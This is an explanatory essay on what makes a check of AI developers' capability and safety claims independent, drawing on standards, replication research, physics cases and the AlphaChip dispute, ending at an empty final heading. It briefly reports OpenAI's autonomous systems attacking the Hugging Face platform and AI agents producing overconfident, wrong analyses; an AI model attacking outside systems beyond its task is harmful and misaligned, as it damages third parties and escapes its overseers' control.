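# What Counts as Independent Evaluation of AI Capability and Safety Claims

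## What does it mean for a check to be independent?

In an independent evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people outside a developer's control check its claims about the AI systems it builds. The developer, a company or laboratory, mostly makes two kinds of claim: that a model can do something, such as write software or solve mathematics problems, and that the model is safe enough to release or continue training. Developers usually test both kinds of claim themselves first. In November 2026, much of the safety testing still took place inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An outside check should add to this in-house testing. How much it adds depends on what the evaluator is independent of and to what degree.

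In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report with a section on automated research and development, meaning AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models to be low. Its own safety staff could check that judgment and would have the best view of the evidence, but their employer would prefer a finding of low risk. A bank that runs its back office on Claude could report how the released models behave there, but that has little bearing on the risk from automated research and development. A university group could test the released models but would have no access to the ones still inside the company.

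METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did the checking, with a small team working for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR also read a private version of the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

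An outsider looked and partly disagreed. Whether that makes the check independent depends on which of several meanings of the word we use.

### Claimants, evaluators and parties

The claimant is whoever makes the claim, here Anthropic, and the evaluator is whoever checks it, here METR. The usual way to describe the relation between them comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), the two bodies that write most international technical standards. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by the evaluator's stake in the thing being tested.

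A first-party check comes from the person or organisation that provides the thing being checked. ISO/IEC also count its designers, owners, investors and promoters as first parties. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a buyer. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Under this scheme, Anthropic's safety staff are a first party, the bank is a second party, and METR is a third party as long as Anthropic does not control it.

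If a provider hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still class the consultant's audit as first-party. Belonging to a separate organization is therefore not enough to make an evaluator independent. ISO/IEC also class regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second-party, because they stand in for users, but this does not imply that the developer controls them. The three labels describe whose interest the evaluator has, and a higher number does not always mean a better check.

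ISO/IEC also distinguish independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another's control or authority. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which they explain as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie, such as money, shares, friendship or the hope of future work, that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one finding. An evaluator can have one without the other. For example, a rival company is outside Anthropic's control but might be biased toward finding fault with it, and a nonprofit that takes no orders from Anthropic may still want to be invited to do more evaluations.

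### Doing the sums again, or doing the test again

None of this describes what the evaluator does, for which science has more exact terms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), commissioned by the US National Science Foundation at the direction of Congress, found that disciplines were using "reproduction" and "replication" in contradictory ways, and defined each. Reproduction means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replication means getting consistent results in a new study of the same question, with newly gathered data.

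METR's work at Anthropic shows the difference between reproducing a result and replicating it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a companion to METR's review, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. One headline figure, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.) The scores were on Anthropic's own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. An analyst who recomputed the 1.9 from those same scores would be reproducing the result, while one who ran the models on fresh tests and scored them again would be replicating it.

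The two catch different mistakes. Reproduction finds errors in the arithmetic and the code, and it reveals choices that the first analyst might not have examined closely. Lorica notes, for example, that the acceleration figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories. But reproduction cannot find a fault in the scores themselves. If the test tasks had leaked into the models' training data, every recomputation would start from the same inflated scores and produce the same result.

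Replication is more likely to find that fault, but a replication that disagrees with the original result does not settle the matter by itself. The National Academies' committee stressed that a failure to replicate can come from error, fraud, or a real source of variation that nobody had known about. It added that whether a result has been replicated is often a matter of degree rather than a pass or a fail.

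Both definitions concern data and methods, not who does the checking. A developer can replicate its own result with new data, but it still has a stake in the answer. An outsider with no such stake can reproduce the result from the developer's files, but this adds no new data. A reader who learns only that somebody "independently confirmed" a claim does not know which of these happened.

### Three dimensions of independence

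Software engineers have had to be more precise than this, since people can die when a flight control program or a reactor's safety system has a fault that its developers missed. To catch such faults, they use independent verification and validation, which checks that the product meets its requirements (verification) and does what its users need (validation). In a discussion of software assurance, the National Academies called independence the "most misunderstood" of the practice's distinguishing features.

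The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the standard for this work, IEEE 1012. The 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), defined independence by three parameters. A newer edition, IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the software and that they form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They should also use their own test tools. Where separate tools would cost too much, IEEE allows sharing, but the checkers must first test the shared tools, in case an error in a tool hides an error in the software.

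Managerial independence means that the organisation responsible for the check is separate from those that build the software and run the project. The checkers choose which parts to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. They submit their findings without needing the developers' prior approval and without direct or indirect pressure from the developers.

Financial independence means that somebody other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. IEEE's reason is that a developer who controls the budget can stop an awkward test without forbidding it, by moving the money elsewhere so that the test isn't finished in time.

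IEEE then described the five most common arrangements and graded each on the three parameters.

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the project's lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
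| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form where failure could kill people or end the mission. The modified and integrated forms rank below it. The modified form saves the customer time by leaving the whole project to one lead contractor, but the checkers then report to a company that is also doing some of the building. In the integrated form, the checkers sit in on reviews and comment on unfinished work so that the developers can fix mistakes early, but the checkers lose some of their fresh perspective. IEEE did not rank one loss above the other, so the forms have a clear order only at the top and the bottom.

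In IEEE's least independent form of checking, called "embedded", the checkers are employees of the developer who attend the same meetings as everybody else and are not assigned to run their own tests. Since September 2026 AI companies have used "embedded" for nearly the reverse, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that such evaluators belong to organisations that the AI companies neither own nor govern. The "embedded assessors" that OpenAI announced in November are staff of four outside organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). IEEE's nearest equivalent is the integrated form, and only if the outsiders keep control of their budget and choice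 of tests.

METR's assessment of Anthropic fits none of the five forms exactly. It does well on financial independence because METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and tokens (metered use of their models), according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its managerial independence is mixed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and METR's partial disagreement supports his claim. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most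 informative for them. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. On the technical side, METR used its own staff and its own interpretation of the problem, but much of the raw material came from Anthropic.

### Freedom, skill and access

An evaluator can score well on all three of IEEE's parameters for independence and still learn very little, because a good check also requires the skill and resources to carry it out and access to what is being tested. Public discussion tends to merge these requirements. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) keeps them apart, raising one doubt about the state of AI evaluators' science and another about their independence. Addressing one would not address the other.

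The inquiry into a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, shows that investigators can be free to report what they find without having the capacity to examine all the material. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged considerably less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' candour about this speaks well for their independence, but their limited capacity to read the material is a reason to trust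 the detailed findings a little less.

In-house testers have the opposite problem. They have access and usually skill, but they answer to whoever made the claim. Other evaluators have skill and freedom but can only send prompts to a model and read the replies. That is too little for many safety questions, because the evidence lies in the model's internal workings or in the company's records. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes its title from the reverse mistake of treating generous access as if it were already a result.

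*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three necessary conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and what the results mean, and to report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, model access, test data or funding. They must also have the operational capability to run and repeat the tests, and the institutional continuity to keep doing so over time.

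One of their cases illustrates the reason. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a joint international test of AI agents in 2025. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and earned co-authorship of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The Kenyan researchers contributed substantially to an evaluation they may not have been able to carry out on their own. In the study's twelve African projects and three joint exercises, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence.

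This is a fair account of what an evaluator needs to remain useful over the years, and it is close to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The narrower ISO/IEC sense works better for judging a single check. Under the broader sense, "not independent" describes both a consultant who takes orders from the developer and an honest academic who has run out of computing credits, and those problems need different remedies. Adan and colleagues do improve on the older standards by including a second source of influence, since an evaluator can be free of the developer under test and still depend on a cloud provider that can withdraw its credits.

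### Why independence adds evidence

Apart from questions of good conduct, independence measurably affects how much a second check should change anyone's mind, even when everyone involved is honest.

A check is less independent when it is open to shared error, meaning a fault in the first result that also affects the second because both rely on the same sample, code, assumptions or incentives. IEEE explained that internal checking is weaker because staff who share the authors' assumptions or development environment can miss an error for the same reason the authors missed it.

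Suppose that a first test has come out in favour of a claim and that a second evaluator now checks it. Let *t* be the chance that a true claim passes the second check. A false claim can pass in two ways. In some share *s* of the cases where the first result was false, the cause of the mistake carries over into the second check, and the claim passes again. In the remaining share, 1 − *s*, nothing carries over, and the claim gets through only by a fresh accident, with chance *f*. Altogether, then, a false claim passes with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the effect of a pass. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

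*t* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

In this example, someone who has seen the first result thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. A true claim passes the second check nine times in ten (*t* = 0.9), and a false claim passes it one time in twenty (*f* = 0.05) if the check is unconnected to the first. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in real evaluations.

| Share of errors that carry over (*s*) | Chance that a false claim passes | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
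|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 18 | about 95% |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 2.7 | about 73% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 1.1 | about 53% |

In the bottom row the second evaluator has done a full day's work and moved the probability by three points.

Making such a check more rigorous helps little. With *s* at 0.3, eliminating every fresh mistake, so that *f* fell to zero, would raise the probability from 73% to 75%, while halving the shared error to 0.15 would raise it to 82%. Adding more checks of the same kind does no better, and many confirmations that all depend on one dataset are worth roughly as much as one. If another evaluator repeats the test and the same hidden fault carries over, the probability after two passes is still about 73%, whereas two passes from completely unconnected checks would raise it above 99%.

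When an evaluator who leans towards the developer rejects a claim, that is strong evidence against it, even if the same evaluator's approval would be weak evidence for it. Such an evaluator tends to pass true and false claims alike, so *t* and *s* are both high. If *t* is 0.99 and *s* is 0.8, a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 5%. On that reasoning, METR's doubt about the warning threshold deserves more weight than its agreement that the risk was low, to the extent that one suspects METR wants to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

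The formula is weak because nobody can look up *s*, and because it combines every kind of carried-over fault into one number, although an evaluator may be well protected against some faults and exposed to others. METR's staff do not receive a salary from Anthropic, so the wish to please an employer does not carry over. But the benchmark scores do, so if Anthropic miscalculated them, METR's growth rate is also wrong. The beliefs of Anthropic's employees carry over too. According to The Indian Express, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If enthusiasm has inflated that estimate, it has misled both Anthropic and METR.

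Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it is always independence from something in particular, such as a payroll, a chain of command, a dataset, a set of tools or a supplier of computing power. METR was outside Anthropic's payroll and chain of command but relied heavily on Anthropic's data. Its work therefore offers considerable reassurance that Anthropic did not distort the conclusions, but much less that the underlying scores are correct.

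## Does a replication by the original authors count?

Under the formal rules of computing research, it does not. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the field's research, awards badges to papers whose main results somebody has obtained again, and that somebody has to be a person or team other than the authors. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines the two badges. A result is "reproduced" if "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts", meaning the author's code, data and other digital materials. It is "replicated" if the outside group gets there with artifacts "which they develop completely independently". (Until mid-May 2020 ACM used the two names the other way round, so an older paper marked "replicated" may have passed only the easier test.)

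Authors who repeat their own result earn neither badge. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls this repeatability and says any well-controlled experiment should achieve it. An AI company whose engineers successfully rerun one of its published experiments has therefore shown only repeatability.

The National Academies' definitions are more lenient and would let authors replicate their own work as long as they gathered new data. ACM's exclusion therefore needs a justification, and the obvious way to look for one is to compare how often authors' repetitions succeed with how often other people's do.

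### Success rates with and without the authors

Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty made that comparison for psychology. Their *Replications in Psychology Research* (2012) covers everything published since 1900 in the 100 psychology journals with the highest five-year impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. They searched for the term "replication" and examined a random sample of 500 matching articles, of which about 68% reported an actual replication. Most of these replications succeeded, but the success rate was significantly lower when the two papers had no author in common. Yong (2012), in *Psychologists do some soul-searching*, reports success rates of 92% with the original authors involved and 65% for independent groups. Around half of the replications came from the original researchers, and many of those appeared in the same paper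 as the original experiment.

Makel and Plucker later did the same for 100 education journals, and also separated the original authors' replications by whether they appeared in the same publication as the original finding. According to the American Educational Research Association's press release *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014), 88.7% of replications succeeded when the original authors published them alongside the original finding. When the replication appeared in a new publication but shared at least one author with the first, 70.6% succeeded. Replications by completely new teams succeeded 54% of the time.

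*Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* re-examined the psychology sample and found that keyword searches of databases miss over 80% of the articles whose authors say they are replicating something. This mostly weakens the estimate of how rare replications are, but the missed replications could also show a larger or smaller gap between original authors and outsiders. A bigger difficulty is that the two groups were not repeating the same experiments, so the gap might come from who did the repeating or from which experiments they picked.

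### Why authors succeed more often

Researchers might choose to repeat the findings they trust most. Authors would then succeed more often because those findings were more likely to be true, rather than because the replications were flawed. If so, findings that authors had already repeated should also do better when outsiders try them.

Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, tested this with data from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists who had tried to replicate 100 published effects. The original papers reported 97 of those effects as statistically significant. If the original estimates were right, about 89 should have been significant again, given the size of the new studies, but 35 were. Effects that authors had shown more than once in their own paper fared no better than the rest. Kunert studied conceptual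 replications, in which authors test the same idea by a different method, so his result does not directly cover exact repeats. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors mainly repeat their firmest results.

A more flattering explanation is that the original authors are more skilled at running the experiment. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, looked at 100 attempts to replicate five studies and found no relationship between an attempt's success and the *h*-index of the researcher who made it. (A researcher with an *h*-index of 20 has published 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times.) But in the Open Science Collaboration's data, teams with more publications obtained slightly larger effects. An *h*-index is also a poor measure of the skill in question, because a famous psychologist may never have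 run this particular experiment, while the original author's research assistant may have run it two hundred times.

Selective reporting explains part of the gap, and the education figures give a rough idea of how much. Authors who fail to repeat a finding before they publish it can drop the finding or leave out the failure, so replications in the original paper should look unusually successful. In the education data, their success rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of replications the same authors published separately. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* surveyed biomedical researchers, 874 of whom said they had tried to replicate one of their own published studies. Of these, 43% had failed at least once, and only 36% had published their most recent attempt. Authors seem to fail to replicate their own work a good deal more often than their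 publications show. They may still fail less often than they do with other people's work, where 82% of those who had tried had failed at least once, though someone who repeats many outside studies also has more chances to fail.

The success rate drops another 17 points between replications the original authors published separately and those by new teams. Selective reporting may also explain some of this gap, and bias probably explains some. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) quotes a warning from the psychologist David Bakan, made almost 50 years earlier, that an investigator who repeats his own work "will inevitably be under the influence of what he has already done". Bakan also warned that someone who repeats a rival's experiment may want to show that the rival was wrong. The new teams' 54% is therefore not a neutral measure of how many findings are true.

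Researchers can bias their results in good faith. They make many small choices, such as when to stop recruiting participants or which outliers to exclude, and can lean the same way each time. Laws gives the example of Daryl Bem, who reported nine experiments with over 1,000 participants in which people's answers seemed to depend on events that had not yet happened. In one, participants remembered more of the words that they would later practise. Psychologists generally concluded that one laboratory, using the field's ordinary methods, could get such a result nine times, and few concluded that people can sense the future.

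An unbiased author can also reproduce an error that is built into the set-up. Laws describes a project in which 25 research teams in several countries repeated ten unpublished experiments on moral judgment from one laboratory. In one experiment, people judged a customer who left the full tip in pennies more harshly than one who left less money in notes. This result replicated consistently in the United States but not elsewhere. If the original researchers had kept testing Americans, they could have repeated the experiment flawlessly for years and still believed that the result applied to people in general.

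We can't tell from the success rates how much of the remaining gap is bias and how much is shared error. The distinction may not matter much to someone reading a single paper, since either one makes a successful replication by the original author weaker evidence than one by an outsider.

### A reassuring study and its retraction

*High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that authors' replications are fine if the authors work carefully enough. Four coordinated laboratories repeated 16 new findings of their own under strict conditions, with large samples and preregistered plans. They replicated each finding four times, with the laboratory that discovered it taking part. Spiegeloog, a student magazine at the University of Amsterdam, reports that 86% of the replications found a significant effect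 in the expected direction, and that the effects were on average 97% as large as in the original studies.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then examined the paper as outsiders and objected, among other things, to how it counted successes. Earlier projects had measured the share of *effects* that replicated, whereas Protzko and colleagues measured the share of all individual *tests* that came out significant. If three out of four laboratories confirm an effect, it counts as 75% successful under the second measure, but as either a success or a failure under the first. The two rates are not comparable, so the contrast with the lower rates in earlier projects was partly due to the formula.

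Jessica (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated for more than seven months. It retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes at length, the authors had misstated the hypotheses that the study was designed to test. They had also claimed to have preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, but had not. The notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and incomplete reporting.

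This removes the best evidence that strict methods make the original authors' involvement harmless, though it doesn't show that the 16 findings are false or that the discovering laboratories skewed their own replications. The authors, several of whom are prominent reformers of scientific practice, also missed or ignored departures from their own rules. Two outsiders found these departures by comparing the paper with its registration.

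### What outsiders may lack

The other side has a serious case, much of it from the sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed scientists trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that a laboratory in Quebec had developed. The design was in print, but Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that everyone who worked only from written articles failed, ending up with something that looked like a laser but would not lase.

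One reason was the length of the wire connecting the laser's top electrode to its large, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram shows only that the two are connected, so a builder who had nothing else to go on naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long and its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) too high. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins calls this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on by contact and do not write down, sometimes because they do not realise that it matters.

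Tacit knowledge can take a long time to pass on. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western laboratories could not repeat them until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Anyone who had counted failed replications in the meantime would have concluded that the Russians were wrong.

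Collins drew from such cases what he calls the experimenter's regress, which he explains in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. A failed replication counts against a finding only if the people who did it were competent, and the usual test of their competence is whether they got the right result. But the two sides disagree about what the right result is, so the argument is circular and can continue indefinitely. With lasers, the dispute can be settled because everyone can see whether a laser works. Early searches for gravitational waves had no such check, because nobody knew whether a good detector should be picking anything up.

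This is a good reason to distrust a single failed replication by outside researchers, but a much weaker reason to accept the authors' own replication instead. If only the authors can do the experiment properly, and getting their result is what proves it was done properly, then no result could count against them.

### Advice without control

A replication can use the original authors' knowledge without relying on their judgment. The authors can explain the procedure, hand over materials and comment on the plan, then leave other people to collect the data, analyse them and decide what they mean. Collins's laser builders needed someone to tell them about the capacitor, but they could tell whether the laser worked without asking the people from Quebec.

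Psychologists disagree about how much input the original authors should have in replications. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* discusses Simone Schnall's view that authors should be allowed to take part in replications of their work. It grants that they probably know more than anyone about how the original study went, but warns that with too much input, their wish for success could subtly influence the result. Among 177 replication studies from 2018 and 2019, *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* found that 9% shared members with the original team, while another 25% reported contact with it but no shared authorship.

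The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* (2022) tested whether advice from the original authors improves replications. It used a classic finding from terror management theory, a social psychology theory about how people cope with knowing that they will die. In the original 1994 study, Americans who had been thinking about their own death became more favourable towards people with pro-American opinions and less favourable towards people with anti-American ones. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the study with 2,220 participants. Some used a procedure that the original authors had helped to design, and others worked without their advice. If the advice included something important that the published paper had left out, the advised laboratories should have found a larger effect.

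Neither group of laboratories found an effect. The estimate across all the laboratories was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, quotes the project's authors as calling their results "non-diagnostic" on the value of author involvement. That seems right, because good advice cannot bring out an effect that isn't there, so the project provides almost no evidence about whether advice helps when the effect is real. It does weaken one defence of this finding, that outsiders fail because they lack the original authors' guidance, since the laboratories with guidance failed too.

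Examples like the laser support consulting the original authors, and their advice barely reduces independence when they have no say over the data. The case for consulting them doesn't depend on showing that it raises the success rate.

### The neutrinos that beat light

In psychology, shared error is hard to separate from the many other kinds of bias that can affect a replication. It is much easier to see in a case from physics, where the original team was careful and open about its doubts but still wrong.

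OPERA was a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, in a beam sent 730 km through the Earth's crust from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The lead was small for a trip of 2.4 milliseconds, but according to the theory of relativity, the neutrinos should not have arrived before light at all.

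The first suspected source of error was the team's method for working out when the neutrinos had departed. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses that lasted about 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell when in a pulse a given neutrino had set out. The team therefore had to combine the arrival times of some 15,000 neutrinos and shift the whole pattern until it matched the shape of the proton pulses. A slight error in the pulse shape could have made the neutrinos appear to arrive 60 nanoseconds early.

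So the team repeated the measurement. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, with wide gaps between them, so each neutrino could be traced to a single pulse. OPERA caught 20 of these neutrinos, and they arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. The anomaly had appeared again in a well-designed replication, with new data and without the weakness that had most worried critics.

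The fault was at the other end of the journey, where a fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal to OPERA's master clock was not fully plugged in. The signal reached the clock late, so the clock ran behind and every neutrino's time stamp was too early. A second, smaller fault in the clock's oscillator worked in the opposite direction and hid part of the error. The short pulses could not reveal either fault, because OPERA timed those 20 neutrinos with the same clock. The team found both faults itself and made them public in February 2012. The final version of its paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), reports an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

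ICARUS, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, had also recorded neutrinos from the short pulses. In March, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that these had travelled at the speed of light, within the margin of error. In May, CERN sent new short pulses, and ICARUS detected 25 neutrinos. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that their travel time differed from light's by 0.10 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.67 and a systematic uncertainty of 2.39. This result rules out, at 90% confidence, speeds more than 1.35 parts per million above that of light. OPERA's anomaly would have required about 25 parts per million.

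ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA. It used the same beam and relied on CERN for the departure times, so a timing fault in Geneva would probably have misled both detectors in the same way. Its measurement was informative because its signals did not pass through the faulty connection. The equipment mattered more than the people, since the OPERA team also got the speed of light when it remeasured the neutrinos' speed with the 2012 beam and a working clock (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*).

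OPERA's repeat in 2011 did rule out chance. If a false claim has a one in twenty chance of passing a test by luck, it has a one in four hundred chance of passing two, as long as the authors fix their analysis in advance and report every attempt. In the shared-error formula, repetition by the authors reduces *f* but leaves *s* unchanged. Authors can lower *s* by changing part of the set-up, as OPERA did with the pulses, but they can only change the parts they think to suspect. They are even less likely to expose their own misconduct, which is why a repeat by Ranga Dias, the physicist whose claims of room-temperature superconductivity *Nature* retracted, would have reassured few of his critics. OPERA's physicists were honest, but recording another thousand neutrinos with the cable still loose would have made their measurement more precise without correcting the error.

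## Can a developer's own staff provide an independent check?

Colleagues who had no part in the original work are better placed to check it than its authors, because they have no result to defend. But they work for the same employer and usually use much of the same equipment and data, so IEEE gave internal checking only a conditional grade on all three of its parameters. The best argument for trusting internal checks comes from physics, where some experiments are too large for outsiders to repeat.

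### Two detectors and a sealed envelope

CERN's Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together inside detectors. Two teams of about 3,000 scientists each used separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to search for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. No other accelerator was powerful enough to confirm a discovery with confidence, so CERN hosted both searches. The teams ran their own analyses and did not share results with each other before the announcement. Their detectors also used different hardware. For example, ATLAS measured the energy of photons with liquid argon, while CMS used crystals of lead tungstate. A fault like OPERA's loose cable would have misled only one team.

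By December 2011 both teams had seen hints of a particle with a mass near 125 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the unit physicists use), so everyone knew where a signal would be welcome. To keep this from influencing them, the CMS analysts did not look at the relevant part of the 2012 data until the collaboration had approved fixed selection rules. On 4 July 2012 both teams announced a new particle. In their papers, ATLAS reported a mass of 126.0 GeV and CMS reported 125.3 GeV, and each team calculated that background processes alone would produce a signal that strong less than once in three million tries.

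The two teams were not fully separate, because they used the same proton beams and many of the same theoretical calculations. But unlike a company's staff, most of the physicists worked for outside universities and institutes in dozens of countries, so CERN's management would have struggled to make either team drop an awkward result.

Nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly, so analysts at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had no real one to practise on and faced Collins's experimenter's regress. To create a test with a known answer, LIGO's leaders authorised a few people to nudge the detectors' mirrors in secret, imitating a passing wave, and told the analysts only that this might happen.

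In September 2010 a strong signal appeared, seemingly from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, and it became known as the Big Dog. The analysts calculated that noise would produce a signal like it about once in 7,000 years. They had finished drafting a paper announcing a discovery when the collaboration met in March 2011 to open the "envelope" and learned that the signal had been planted. The analysts had also noticed a signal injected in 2007, but did not think it strong enough to claim as a discovery.

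Such a test checks nearly every step from the mirrors to the draft paper, and it tests people who badly want to make a discovery. It cannot reveal a mistake in the theory of what waves look like, because the people who plant the signal rely on the same theory.

In both cases, separating the groups kept a fault or preference in one from reaching the other. Blinding kept the analysts from steering towards the answer they hoped for, because they could not see the result. A rule fixed in advance determined when everyone would look, so nobody could wait for a better result or quietly forget a bad one. LIGO's analysts had to commit to their conclusions in writing before they learned the answer.

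### AlphaChip inside Google

Google had capable internal checkers but no such rule when a dispute arose over its work on chip design. A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, among many tiny cells. Where the macros sit affects wire length, and therefore the chip's speed and power use. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, reported that an AI system could arrange a chip's components in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of engineers, who took months.

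The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, learns by trial and error. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, then receives a score called the proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, crowding and congestion. The Google researchers tested it on blocks of the company's own AI processor, the TPU. They compared it with human designers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it.

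According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a second Google team, TF-Agents, then repeated the work. The team first obtained the *Nature* results with the authors' code, then wrote its own implementation, obtained the results again, and published that version in 2022. If TF-Agents had been outside Google, this work would have nearly met the requirements for both of ACM's badges.

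But another group at Google, working with outside co-authors, reached the opposite conclusion. They had access to the TPU blocks and internal code, and reported that a better implementation of simulated annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time. A Google committee declined to let them publish their draft. Goldie and colleagues quote the committee's finding that the experiments did not support the draft's claims, and that the independent reproduction of AlphaChip's results cast doubt on the draft's figures. Goldie and colleagues also say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip layouts than the draft reported.

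The committee may have been right, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because Google made the claim and also decided which of its two internal checks to publish. The draft came out only as an anonymous PDF. Google fired one of the draft's authors in 2022, and he sued, alleging fraud in the AlphaChip research. The AlphaChip authors deny the allegation and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the fired author had admitted he had no evidence.

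### The outside assessment and the reply

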